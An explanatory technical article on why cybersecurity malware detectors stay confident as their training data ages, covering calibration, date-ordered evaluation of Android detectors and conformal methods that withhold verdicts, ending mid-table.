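# Cybersecurity models trained on outdated data: why they stay confident and how they are monitored and retrained

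## Why a model's confidence does not fall as its training data ages

Cybersecurity relies heavily on machine-learning models to separate malware from goodware (benign software), pick out unusual network traffic and estimate which software flaws attackers are likely to exploit. Developers train such a model on past examples, install it and leave it unchanged until the next retraining. In the meantime, attackers write new malware, software makers publish new versions and companies rearrange their networks. Drift is this change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relation between that data and the correct answer.

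A model's accuracy tends to fall under drift, but its confidence score, a number meant to show how likely each output is to be right, often stays high. The security team then sees verdicts that look as confident as before, though more of them are wrong. The score stays high because of how the model computes it.

### From a file to a score

A malware detector is trained on files that analysts or antivirus scanners have already labelled as malware or goodware. A program turns each file into a list of numbers called features. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, rebuilt four Android detectors that work this way. One of them, DeepDrebin, represents an app as a row of ones and zeros, each marking whether the app has a certain feature, such as requesting a particular permission.

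In the simplest kind of model, every feature has a weight, and the model adds up the weights of the features it finds:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the features, w₁ to wₙ the weights and b a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), then converts z to a number between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives 0.5, a z of 2 gives 0.88 and a z of 5 gives 0.993. Li and colleagues' detectors return "malware" at 0.5 or above and "goodware" below. A neural network has further layers of weights between the features and the final sum (DeepDrebin has two, of 200 units each), but the last step is the same. With more than two classes, the softmax function replaces the sigmoid. It raises e to the power of each class's total, then divides each result by their sum so that they add up to 1.

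Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. Suppose 1,000 training files share a certain pattern and otherwise look alike to the model, and 20 of them are malware. The usual training penalty for this group is −20 ln p − 980 ln(1 − p), where p is the score, and it is lowest at p = 0.02. A well-fitted model therefore has a z of about −3.9 for these files and a score of 2%.

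Later, attackers adopt the pattern, and 300 of the next 1,000 files that carry it are malware. The features and weights are the same, so z is still −3.9 and the output is still 2%. The model classifies each of these files as "goodware" with 98% confidence, and it is wrong about 300 of them.

The model calculates its confidence score from the features of a file and the weights it learned from the training examples. The calculation does not include the current date or the age of the training data. A developer could add the date as a feature, but no training example has a date later than the end of training, so the model could not learn from the examples how a later date should change the score. Language models have the same limitation at their knowledge cutoff, the date after which their training data contains little or nothing.

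### Three kinds of drift

Researchers define these terms differently. Li and colleagues use "concept drift" only for a change in the probability of a label given the input, and "dataset shift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) use the two terms interchangeably in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*. A security team mainly needs to know whether it can detect a change before it has labels, and the answer differs across three cases.

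**New kinds of input.** Malware authors add functions, port their code to other systems and hide it by packing or encryption. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) also lists changes not intended as evasion, such as new compiler versions and library updates, which affect harmless software too. A team can detect new inputs without labels by comparing the features of files from one period with those from the next. In one of the paper's methods, a second classifier is trained to tell older files from newer ones. If it does no better than chance, the two sets look alike. The paper tests one malware family at a time, but a team can run the same test on all incoming files without labeling them. If the classifier can tell the two sets apart, that shows only that the inputs have changed, and the old model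 may still classify them correctly.

The share of files that are malware can change even if malware and goodware each look the same as before. If the ratio of malicious to benign files doubles, files that had a 2% chance of being malicious now have about a 4% chance, but a model that hasn't been retrained still scores them at 2%. The number of alarms also changes, which reveals part of the shift without labels. But a new version of a popular program can also set off more alarms, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which of the two happened.

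An input can change meaning without changing the model's confidence. In the example above, 1,000 files carried the pattern before and 1,000 carry it now, and the features and scores have the same distributions as before. No statistic computed from the features or scores can reveal that 280 more of the files are malicious, so detecting the change requires labels.

### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

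The score measures a file's distance from the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs where z is 0 and the two verdicts are equally likely. It does not measure how closely the file resembles the training examples, so a new kind of file does not necessarily score near 0.5. In a model where each of eight features common in old goodware subtracts 1 from z, a new program with all eight gets a z of −8 and a malware score of about 0.03%. This happens even if no training file had that combination of features, because the model has no term for the combination's novelty.

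*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a strong form of this for a very common class of neural networks. A ReLU is a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network built from these units divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class total is a weighted sum of the inputs.

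In the proof, all of an input's features are multiplied by a growing number α. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the input eventually enters one and stays there. From then on, the gap between the leading class's score and each of the others grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns that growing gap into a confidence that approaches 1. With two classes and a gap equal to α, the confidence is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, on the mild condition that no two classes have identical weights in any region.

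Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, does not help here. It divides all the class totals by a constant T, which developers choose on held-out data so that the confidence scores match the observed accuracy. For any fixed T, the confidence still tends to 1 as the input moves away from the training data. Rejecting low-confidence predictions, another common remedy, does not help either, because predictions on such inputs have high confidence. Hein and colleagues also showed that not all classifiers behave this way. In a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its closeness to stored examples, the confidence scores approach an even split between the classes as the input moves away from those examples.

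The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, and many real inputs cannot. Pixels have a maximum brightness, and DeepDrebin's features are either 0 or 1. MultimodalNN, another detector in the study by Li and colleagues, comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions because it counts how often features occur. For bounded inputs, the evidence that confidence stays high comes from experiments. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and its average confidence on new photographs from the same set was 0.95. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, its average confidence fell to 0.80, still far above the 0.10 it would have if it gave every class equal probability.

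Retraining the network to score all classes equally on artificial noise lowered its confidence on the house numbers to 0.26 without reducing accuracy on the original task. Its confidence stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects. New malware is probably closer to the CIFAR-100 case, since much of it descends from old malware or imitates legitimate software.

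### Calibration, and what drift does to it

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with the observed share of correct outputs: of all the verdicts given at 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into buckets by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bucket, and averages the gaps, with each bucket weighted by the number of predictions in it:

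ECE = Σ (bucket size / total) × |accuracy − average confidence|

An invented detector that gives 1,000 verdicts in each period shows the arithmetic.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Correct at release | Correct a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 760 (95%) | 640 (80%) |
| 70% | 200 | 140 (70%) | 120 (60%) |

At release both gaps are zero, so the ECE is zero. A year later the gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, and the ECE is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.14. Accuracy has fallen from 90% to 76%, while average confidence has stayed at 90%. For detectors with only two classes, Li and colleagues use a variant that compares the average malware score in a bucket with the share of malware in it. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) points out a weakness, which is that the result depends somewhat on the choice of buckets.

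Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of how calibration holds up when data changes, in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained image, text and advertising models, altered the test data in increasing steps, and compared several ways of producing confidence scores. For the larger image sets, they used 16 kinds of distortion at five intensities. With every method, accuracy and calibration got worse as the alterations grew, and good calibration on the original data did not usually carry over to the altered data. Temperature scaling worked on the original data and under small changes, but fell behind other methods as the changes grew. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, held up best, and five networks were enough for most of the gain.

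Their advertising test used the data most similar to security data. It covered 37 million records with 26 categorical features each, and the experimenters randomly replaced feature values to imitate categories that appear and disappear over time. In this test, temperature scaling worsened the model's Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and what happened).

Later work on images confirms most of this, with one qualification. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six network designs on 97 altered versions of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. Confidence generally rose relative to accuracy in all six. The three older designs started out roughly calibrated or overconfident and became more overconfident. The three newer ones started out underconfident, so the same shift improved their calibration. On one re-collected set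 of photographs, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the newer designs fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older designs rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The newer networks' initial underconfidence gives them a useful margin of safety, but the improvement does not mean that they detect the change. Recalibrating them on the original data removes that margin. Under the two most severe levels of distortion, every recalibration method left one of the newer networks, EVA, worse calibrated than no recalibration.

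*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite-image models, reports a similar result for temperature scaling. Under heavy cloud, scaling fitted on clear images left the ECE almost unchanged, moving it from 0.400 to 0.403. Some measures do help. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with real changes of hospital scanner, region or population. Using ensembles and starting from a large pretrained model both improved calibration, and adding a few unrelated images to the calibration data helped single models. Better calibration on changed data often meant worse calibration on familiar data, which a security team would have to accept every day to protect against a change that might not happen.

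The most direct evidence for security models comes from Li and colleagues, who combined their four Android detectors with six ways of producing confidence scores. They trained the detectors on a collection of apps from before 2013 and tested them on apps from another source. DeepDrebin's accuracy fell from 99.28% to 63.96%, and its ECE rose from 0.006 to 0.359. With temperature scaling, the ECE was still 0.363. These figures overstate the effect of unfamiliar apps because the proportion of malware also changed, from about 12% of the first collection to 97% of the second. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on malware and on goodware, corrects for this change and fell less, from 97.9% to 77.6%.

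A second experiment better isolates the effect of time. Li and colleagues trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them month by month on apps from 2015 and 2016. Balanced accuracy declined markedly, but 22 of the 24 combinations still gave most of the newer apps scores close to 0 or 1. The two exceptions used variational Bayesian inference, in which the model learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages over them.

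### Good calibration does not guarantee good error ranking

Analysts need to know which verdicts to check first, but they rarely need the exact probability that a verdict is wrong. Deciding what to check first depends on error ranking, which is how well the confidence score places wrong predictions below correct ones, whatever the numerical values.

A detector can be well calibrated without giving its errors lower confidence than its correct verdicts, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a detector is right on 900 of 1,000 files and gives every verdict 90% confidence. Its ECE is zero, but an analyst with time to check 100 files could only pick them at random, and would find about 10 of the 100 errors. Ovadia and colleagues make the same point about a model that returns the overall base rate for every input, which is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Now suppose another detector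 with the same accuracy gives 99% confidence to each correct verdict and 98% to each wrong one. Its ECE is about 0.11, which is poor, but its 100 least confident verdicts are the 100 errors.

Recalibration therefore cannot repair a bad ranking. In a two-class detector, temperature scaling stretches or compresses the scores without changing their order. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) treats ranking error, noise in the data, the limits of the model, and changes in the data as separate sources of failure. To improve the ranking, a developer has to change what the score is computed from.

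Herzog and colleagues apply this to malware, where they measure error ranking with risk–coverage curves (the error rate among accepted verdicts, plotted against the share accepted). CADE, one of the detectors they examined, flags apps that lie far from the groups it saw in training. Its errors were concentrated among apps at ordinary distances, where confidence was high. Novelty is therefore only part of the problem, because a check for unfamiliar files misses malware that looks familiar.

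### Late ground truth

Ground truth is the correct label of an item, and every measure of detection quality depends on it. Precision is the share of alarms that are right. Recall is the share of malicious items that the detector catches. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 files are malware, and that a detector raises 80 alarms, 60 of them correct. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is 0.67. Its accuracy is 94%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would reach 90% on the same files, which is why malware studies prefer F1. F1 still has a weakness under drift, because it depends on the proportion of files that are malware. If only 50 of the 1,000 files are malware, the same detector, with the same recall and the same rate of false alarms on goodware, has an F1 of about 0.59.

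Laboratory data is labeled from the start, but once a model is in use, labels come weeks or months later, if at all. Kalný and colleagues note that this delay limits the use of the most common statistical drift tests for malware, because those tests track a model's error rate. Herzog and colleagues observe that until labels are available, the model's own confidence is the only signal of the quality of its decisions. If labels take three months, a decline that begins in January shows up in the F1 figures in April.

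Labels are also scarce and not always reliable. Herzog and colleagues report that the security company Kaspersky counted 815,735 new malicious Android installation packages in 2025, while their experiments assume that analysts can label between 50 and 400 apps a month. Researchers often use the votes of antivirus scanners instead. Li and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four of more than 70 scanners flagged it and as goodware if none did, and discarded the rest. This rule would count new malware as goodware if no scanner recognised it yet.

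The delay also hides missed malware more than false alarms. An analyst reviews a false alarm and finds the mistake, but malware that scored 2% sets off no alarm, so nobody looks at it until it does damage or a scanner elsewhere detects it.

A team can detect some problems before labels arrive. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a Windows malware detector trained on three months of files and then tested on each later month. Its ranking stayed almost perfect, with a random malicious file always at least 99.8% likely to outscore a random benign one. But the alarm threshold had been set so that 0.1% of goodware would trigger it, and 0.35% did in one month and 0.62% in another. The paper recommends monitoring how often files trigger the alarm, which requires no labels. This would reveal a surge in false alarms, but not the 300 malicious files in the earlier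 example, which all scored 2% and triggered no alarm.

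## Android malware detectors tested in date order

By the late 2010s, researchers had published F1 scores of up to 0.99 out of 1 for Android malware detectors. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that these scores were high largely because of how the tests were designed. Many tests mixed apps of all ages, so they could not show how well a detector works on apps newer than its training data. Pendlebury and colleagues retested three published detectors, training them on one year of apps and testing them on apps from the next two years. One of them, MaMaDroid, scored an F1 of 0.83 with mixed dates and 0.32 in date order.

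### How a random split leaks the future

The usual test is ten-fold cross-validation. A researcher randomly divides a collection into ten parts, trains the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing. This works if old and new files are alike, but malware comes in families of closely related programs, and new families keep appearing.

Suppose a malware family first appears in June 2016 and the collection contains ten variants of it. When one variant is in the test part, most of the other nine are in the training parts, so the model has already learned what the family looks like. A detector installed at the end of 2014 could not have been trained on any of them.

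Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a realistic test. The rule on date order came from earlier researchers, and the other two were new.

1. Every training file must be older than every test file.
2. In each test period, the goodware and the malware must come from the same dates. Some researchers had combined malware from one source with newer goodware from another. A model can then tell the two apart by age, for example by a system function that Android added after the malware appeared, and score well without learning much about malware.
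3. The share of malware among the test files must match the share in real use. Estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and the paper settled on 10%. Developers may still choose any mix for the training files.

The rule on class ratio matters because F1 rises with the share of malware. MaMaDroid's published F1 of 0.99 came from a collection that was 86% malware. If 90% of the test files are malware, a detector that flags every file has a precision of 90%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.95.

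### Area under time

Pendlebury and colleagues took 129,728 apps dated January 2014 to December 2016 from AndroZoo, a public research archive. They labeled the apps using VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through dozens of antivirus scanners. Like Li and colleagues, they counted an app as malware if at least four scanners flagged it and as goodware if none did. About 10% of the apps were malware. They trained the detectors on the 2014 apps, then tested them on each month of 2015 and 2016 without retraining.

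This produces 24 monthly F1 scores per detector. To compare detectors by a single number, the paper introduced the area under time (AUT):

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ (f(k) + f(k+1)) / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

Here N is the number of months and f(k) is the F1 score in month k. Each term is the average F1 of two neighbouring months. For monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the three averages are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1.8. Dividing by 3 gives an AUT of 0.6. A detector with a perfect F1 in every month would have an AUT of 1.

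A detector that stayed at 0.6 throughout would also have an AUT of 0.6, as would one that rose steadily from 0.3 to 0.9. AUT averages a detector's performance over the whole period, so only the monthly curve shows whether it was getting worse.

### F1 before and after the rules

Drebin uses a weighted sum of the kind described earlier. DeepDrebin, the neural network that Li and colleagues also tested, uses the same features as Drebin. MaMaDroid records how often one kind of system function calls another and passes these frequencies to a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote.

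| Detector | Random split, 90% malware | Random split, 10% malware | Date order, 10% malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| DeepDrebin | – | similar to Drebin | 0.64 |

The last column gives AUTs over 24 months. Pendlebury and colleagues plot DeepDrebin's random-split score without giving the number, and describe it as similar to Drebin's.

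Breaking just one rule could hide much of the loss. When the goodware and malware came from different dates, MaMaDroid's F1 was 0.65, twice its realistic score. In a date-ordered run where 90% of both the training and test files were malware, Drebin's F1 was 0.94 and MaMaDroid's was 0.96. A detector that flagged every file would score about the same, so these high scores are not evidence that the detectors held up over time.

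Most of the errors in the realistic test were missed malware. Over the two years, MaMaDroid missed 5,689 malicious apps and raised 274 false alarms. Its precision averaged 0.77 and its recall averaged 0.20. Drebin missed 3,851 and raised 965 false alarms.

Changing the mix of training files can recover part of this loss without newer data. Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share of malware in the training files and chose that share using only the 2014 apps. When half the training files were malicious, MaMaDroid's AUT rose from 0.32 to 0.53. It missed 2,689 malicious apps instead of 5,689, but its false alarms rose from 274 to 4,160. DeepDrebin's AUT barely changed with the same adjustment, rising from 0.64 to 0.65. They also tested active learning and rejecting uncertain files, which later sections cover.

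The rules also changed which detector looked best. MaMaDroid had the highest published score. With random splits of the shared collection, Drebin and DeepDrebin were level. In the date-ordered test, DeepDrebin was ahead overall, although Drebin did better in the first few months. Pendlebury and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that MaMaDroid's features capture relations between function calls that soon go out of date, and that a linear model such as Drebin relies too heavily on a few features.

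In the extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) enlarged the collection to 259,230 apps and continued it to 2018. They dropped MaMaDroid because it performed poorly in the first study. They also tested Windows programs and PDF files and found less pronounced drift, so the size of the Android decline does not apply to other kinds of file.

### What newer collections show

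The original test covers only two years, and both are now a decade old. Three newer collections extend the evidence.

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected just over a million apps from AndroZoo and used the same kind of features as Drebin. They trained four models on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year to test the models on apps from the same period. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, did best on the held-back months, with an F1 of 0.97. Its F1 fell to 0.59 on apps from 2016–2017 and 0.47 on apps from 2018–2025.

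Recall fell from 98% to 49% and then to 36%, while the share of goodware flagged as malware fell from 2.7% to 1.9% and then to 1.3%. A team that judged the ageing detector by its false alarms would have thought it was improving.

The decline was uneven. F1 dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat in 2019–2022 and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. A retraining schedule that assumes a constant rate of decay would therefore update models too rarely in some years and more often than needed in others.

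In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) examined whether other kinds of evidence about an app stay useful for longer. For each of 858,859 apps they collected static features (read from the app's files), a record of its behaviour in an isolated test environment, and features of the graph that shows which functions call which. Detection got much worse over time with all three. When LightGBM was trained on 2013 apps, its F1 with static features was 0.92 on apps from 2014, 0.40 on 2016–2017 and 0.36 on 2018–2025. With behaviour records, F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.35 and then 0.25 over the same periods. The best combination of features did no better than static features alone on 2016–2017, but reached 0.48 on 2018–2025.

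The models in this test lost less of their ability to rank malicious apps above benign ones than the F1 scores suggest. With static features, the chance that a random malicious app outscored a random benign one fell from 98% to 82%, then rose to 84%. Much of the newer malware still scored higher than most benign apps, but not high enough to set off an alarm. A lower alarm threshold would catch some of it but would also cause more false alarms.

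Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, built a collection of apps for 2021–2023 called Hypercube, which is also used in a later test of confidence scores. They took apps only from Google Play, dated them by when they appeared in the store, and counted an app as malware if at least two scanners flagged it. They calculated that a representative sample, based on file size, ten permissions and year of release, needed 19,645 malicious and 26,946 benign apps. They then raised the number of benign apps to 176,805 to keep malware at 10%.

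Chow and colleagues tested five detectors on it. They repeated the test with successive training periods and averaged the AUTs, a measure they call A-AUT. HCC scored highest at 0.46, Drebin scored 0.43, and RAMDA scored lowest at 0.27. These averages also reflect how difficult the collection is, so they do not show how much of the low scores is due to outdated training data.

| Collection | Years | Apps | Malware if flagged by | Result in date order |
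|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMDA | 2013–2025, without 2015 | 1,008,381 | 4 or more scanners | F1 from 0.97 to 0.59, then 0.47 |
| McNdroid | 2013–2025, without 2015 | 858,859 | 4 or more scanners | F1 from 0.92 to 0.40, then 0.36 (static features) |
| Hypercube | 2021–2023 | 196,450 | 2 or more scanners | average AUT of 0.27 to 0.46 |

### How much of the decay comes from the data

Chow and colleagues give good reason to suspect that some of this decline comes from how researchers build their collections. They ran the same five detectors on two existing collections, APIGraph and Transcendent, both of which satisfy the three rules. Over the same years, 2014–2018, the detectors consistently scored higher on APIGraph. HCC, for example, had an average AUT of 0.91 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent.

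Flaws in the data probably don't explain the whole decline, because Pendlebury and colleagues used the same apps, labels and overall share of malware in their random and date-ordered tests.

**Class ratios.** Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and benign apps but could not find enough recent malware. Malware makes up 51% of their 2013 apps but only 0.05% of their 2025 apps (23 of 44,663). With so little malware, even a low false-alarm rate makes F1 low. At the average false-alarm rate for 2018–2025, a detector that caught all 23 malicious apps from 2025 would also flag about 580 benign ones, giving an F1 of 0.07. The F1 of 0.47 for 2018–2025 therefore overstates the effect of age.

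The drop in F1 to 0.59 in 2016–2017 is better evidence. Malware was scarcest in 2017, at 22% of the apps. With its original recall and false-alarm rate, the model would still have had an F1 of about 0.94 on that mix. Recall, which does not depend on the class ratio, fell by half.

On Hypercube, Drebin averaged 0.43 when malware made up 10% of the apps and 0.59 when there was less goodware and malware made up 42%. The number of malicious apps was the same in both cases, so the difference directly measures the effect of class ratio.

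Pendlebury and colleagues relied on each app's build date. An attacker can easily change this date, and Android development kits released after 2016 remove it by default. The researchers compared it with the day VirusTotal first received the file for 25,000 apps, and the two always matched within the years of the study.

Chow and colleagues found that VirusTotal's dates are a poor guide to when an app reached the public. They compared the monthly pattern of VirusTotal dates with that of store dates for 430,000 Google Play apps from 2021–2023. On a scale where 1 means identical, the yearly averages were between 0.13 and 0.23. The agreement Pendlebury and colleagues found therefore does not prove that either date is when users first encountered the app. LAMDA and McNdroid use submission dates, which have a similar weakness.

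Random dating errors would probably hide decay rather than create it, because they put some newer files into the training set and make a date-ordered test more like a random one. The effect of systematic errors is harder to judge. Chow and colleagues resampled Transcendent from the 2019 and 2025 versions of AndroZoo, using the same rules and date range. In the 2025 sample, more of the malware dated 2017 and 2018 belonged to families present in the training year, because old malware had resurfaced and entered the archive since 2019. The year researchers assemble a collection therefore affects how much its malware seems to change.

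Chow and colleagues trained and tested detectors on apps from Google Play and other app stores, without separating the apps by date. Drebin's F1 was 0.78 when it was trained and tested on Google Play apps, but 0.27 when it was trained on Google Play apps and tested on apps from the other stores. This drop was not due to time, yet it is larger than the one Pendlebury and colleagues measured for Drebin.

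Taking benign apps and malware from different stores can also inflate scores. Drebin scored 0.90 when the benign apps came from Google Play and the malware came from other stores. The same kind of model scored 0.08 when tested on the reverse arrangement, because it had learned to recognise the store.

The most serious objection is that a date-ordered test will count a yearly shift in the mix of app stores as ageing. Such a shift could affect results on Transcendent, which takes 38% of its malware but only 3% of its goodware from Anzhi, a Chinese app store. LAMDA and McNdroid select apps by year and label but not by store, so their figures could include some of this effect. Hypercube avoids the problem by using one store, and detectors still did poorly on it.

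Antivirus scanners give conflicting results that change over time, so some apps labelled as malware may be harmless. Haque and colleagues checked their labels against later VirusTotal results. Among the apps they had labelled as malware, 5.2% from 2017 and 3.2% from 2018 no longer had any detections. The share was below 1% in every other year. Even if the model had classified all of the 2017 apps without detections as goodware, its recall for that year would have fallen by only about five percentage points.

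They also repeated the test ten times, once for each number of scanners from 4 to 13, keeping only malware that exactly that many scanners had flagged. LightGBM's F1 was between 0.69 and 0.86 on familiar data and between 0.16 and 0.25 on data from 2016–2017. The decline was severe even for malware that many scanners had flagged, so borderline labels are an unlikely cause.

A strict labelling rule can make a detector look more durable than it is, because malware that many scanners recognise tends to be easier to detect. The APIGraph collection counts an app as malware only if at least 15 scanners flag it, and HCC had an AUT of 0.84 over its last 18 months. When Chow and colleagues resampled the malware, the AUT fell to 0.79 with a minimum of four detections and 0.68 with a minimum of two. Some of that drop may come from harmless apps that two scanners flagged by mistake. On Transcendent, changing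 the minimum made no clear difference.

A detector can also do well because its training year happened to be informative or because little changed in the following year. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck. On the Transcendent dataset, they trained each detector on one year and tested it on the next, for four successive pairs of years. AUT ranged from 0.63 to 0.80 for Drebin and from 0.42 to 0.83 for MalScan, which uses call graphs.

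The ranking of the detectors changed too. DeepDrebin scored lower than Drebin when both were trained on 2016 apps, 0.55 against 0.63, and slightly higher when both were trained on 2017 apps. Averaged over the four pairs, Drebin scored 0.72 and DeepDrebin 0.70, but on APIGraph DeepDrebin scored 0.90 and Drebin 0.88. DeepDrebin's lead in the original study is therefore weak evidence that neural networks age more slowly. A security team choosing between detectors would need to compare them over several training years. Researchers had done this for only 7 of the 42 Android collections that Chow and colleagues surveyed.

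## Malware detectors that withhold a verdict on unfamiliar files

An ageing detector does less harm if it abstains on files it can no longer classify reliably and leaves them to an analyst. The simplest method withholds any verdict with a low confidence score, but it does not help when the detector misclassifies new malware with high confidence. Several research groups have therefore added a second check, which compares each file with the training examples that support its verdict.

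A classifier's score compares the classes with each other, so a file that fits goodware poorly and malware even worse can still get a high goodware score. The second check measures how unusual the file is within one class at a time, so a file labeled goodware is compared only with known goodware.

### Credibility

In *Transcend*, Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017) built such a check, called conformal evaluation, to spot an ageing classifier before its performance fell. In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) explained why the method should work and released a faster version named Transcendent.

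The method starts from a nonconformity measure, a formula that gives a file a higher number the less it resembles a set of earlier files. One possible measure is the file's distance from the average of its class. Developers compute it for a set of calibration files whose labels they know, and then for each new file. The p-value is the share of calibration files in a class that are at least as unusual as the new one:

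p = (calibration scores ≥ the new file's score) / (all calibration scores in the class)

The p-value for the class the model has predicted is the file's credibility.

Suppose ten goodware calibration files lie at distances of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.2, 2.7 and 4.5 from the goodware average. A new file has a z of −3.9, so the model classifies it as goodware with 98% confidence. Its distance is 4.1. Only one of the ten calibration files, the one at 4.5, is at least that far away, so the new file's credibility is 0.1. Another file with the same z but a distance of 1.5 would have a credibility of 0.5, because five calibration files lie farther out. The two files get the same confidence because z reflects only the weighted sum of each file's features. The distance also counts unusual features that have little weight or cancel each other out in that sum.

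Each class has its own threshold because the typical credibility of wrong verdicts may differ between "goodware" and "malware". If the goodware threshold is 0.2, the system withholds its verdict on the first file and accepts its verdict on the second. To set the thresholds, Barbero and colleagues tried random pairs of values on the calibration files. Among the pairs that withheld fewer than 15% of verdicts, they kept the one with the highest F1 on accepted verdicts.

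A verdict's credibility depends on the nonconformity measure. For a linear model such as Drebin, Barbero and colleagues illustrate the method by measuring closeness to the decision boundary, so the files nearest the boundary count as the most unusual. A verdict with 98% confidence then has low credibility only if most calibration files had even higher confidence. If nine of ten goodware files had more than 99% confidence and the tenth had 97%, the new file's credibility would again be 0.1.

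But a boundary-based measure can miss unfamiliar files. The new program from the earlier example, with a z of −8, is farther from the boundary than most goodware, so its credibility would be close to 1.

### What the p-value assumes

Conformal evaluation takes its p-values from conformal prediction, a statistical method that outputs a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. The guarantee requires that every new file belong to a class the model has seen and that the data be exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of the old and new files is equally probable.

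If goodware is exchangeable and the calibration set is large, about 10% of new goodware will have a p-value of 0.1 or less for its class. A much higher share suggests drift, and a team can see a rise in low-credibility verdicts without waiting for labels. Barbero and colleagues recommend treating a rising share of withheld verdicts as a reason to retrain.

Drift breaks the assumption that new files are exchangeable with the calibration files, and the detector withholds a verdict when it sees signs of this. That works only if the changed files get unusual scores, and malware with the same features as goodware does not. Drift also invalidates the limits set during calibration, so a detector tuned to withhold fewer than 15% of verdicts may later withhold many more.

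Barbero and colleagues also tested CP-Reject, an earlier method that relies on the conformal guarantee itself to decide which predictions to keep. On Android apps that changed over time, its F1 was about the same for kept predictions, rejected predictions and all predictions together, so it failed to separate the predictions affected by drift from the rest.

### Calibrating without retraining for every file

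A model has already been fitted to its training files, so comparing a new file's score with theirs would make the new file look too unusual. The original Transcend solved this by scoring each training file with a classifier retrained on all the others. Barbero and colleagues estimated that this would take 1.9 years of processor time on their Android data, where training the classifier once took about ten minutes. They proposed three variants that need less computation.

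The approximate version leaves out a tenth of the files at a time and pools the resulting scores. It assumes that removing a batch moves the decision boundary about as little as removing one file would.

An inductive conformal evaluator splits the training data once, using one part to train the classifier and the other only for calibration. This is fast, but the classifier trains on less data, and an unlucky split can produce poor thresholds.

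A cross-conformal evaluator repeats the inductive procedure on ten splits and keeps all ten classifiers with their calibration sets. It accepts a verdict if a majority of the ten accept it. A team can change the required majority after installation, for instance raising it to withhold more verdicts when missed malware would be especially harmful. The ten models need more memory, but they can run in parallel.

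The variants that need less computation seem to perform about as well as the original method. In a small test on Windows files, where the original was feasible to run, the F1 score of accepted verdicts averaged 0.97 over seven months with the original, 0.94 with the inductive variant and 1.00 with the cross-conformal one.

### Transcendent on five years of Android apps

The first evaluation of Transcend made drift easier to find than it usually is, because Jordaney and colleagues simulated it by combining two Android collections, Drebin and Marvin. Barbero and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the features of the training malware differed from those of the test malware. The divergence was 697 for the combined collections and averaged 190 for apps from a single archive in date order.

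Their own test used 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious apps from AndroZoo, dated 2014 to 2018, and followed the rules in *TESSERACT*, by Pendlebury and colleagues. Drebin was trained and calibrated on the 2014 apps, then tested on apps from each of the next 48 months. The F1 columns give the area under time, which summarizes F1 across those months.

| Variant | Processor time | F1, all verdicts | F1, accepted | F1, withheld | F1, accepted by probability |
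|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate | 46 hours | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Inductive | 12 hours | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Cross-conformal | about 36 hours | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.53 |

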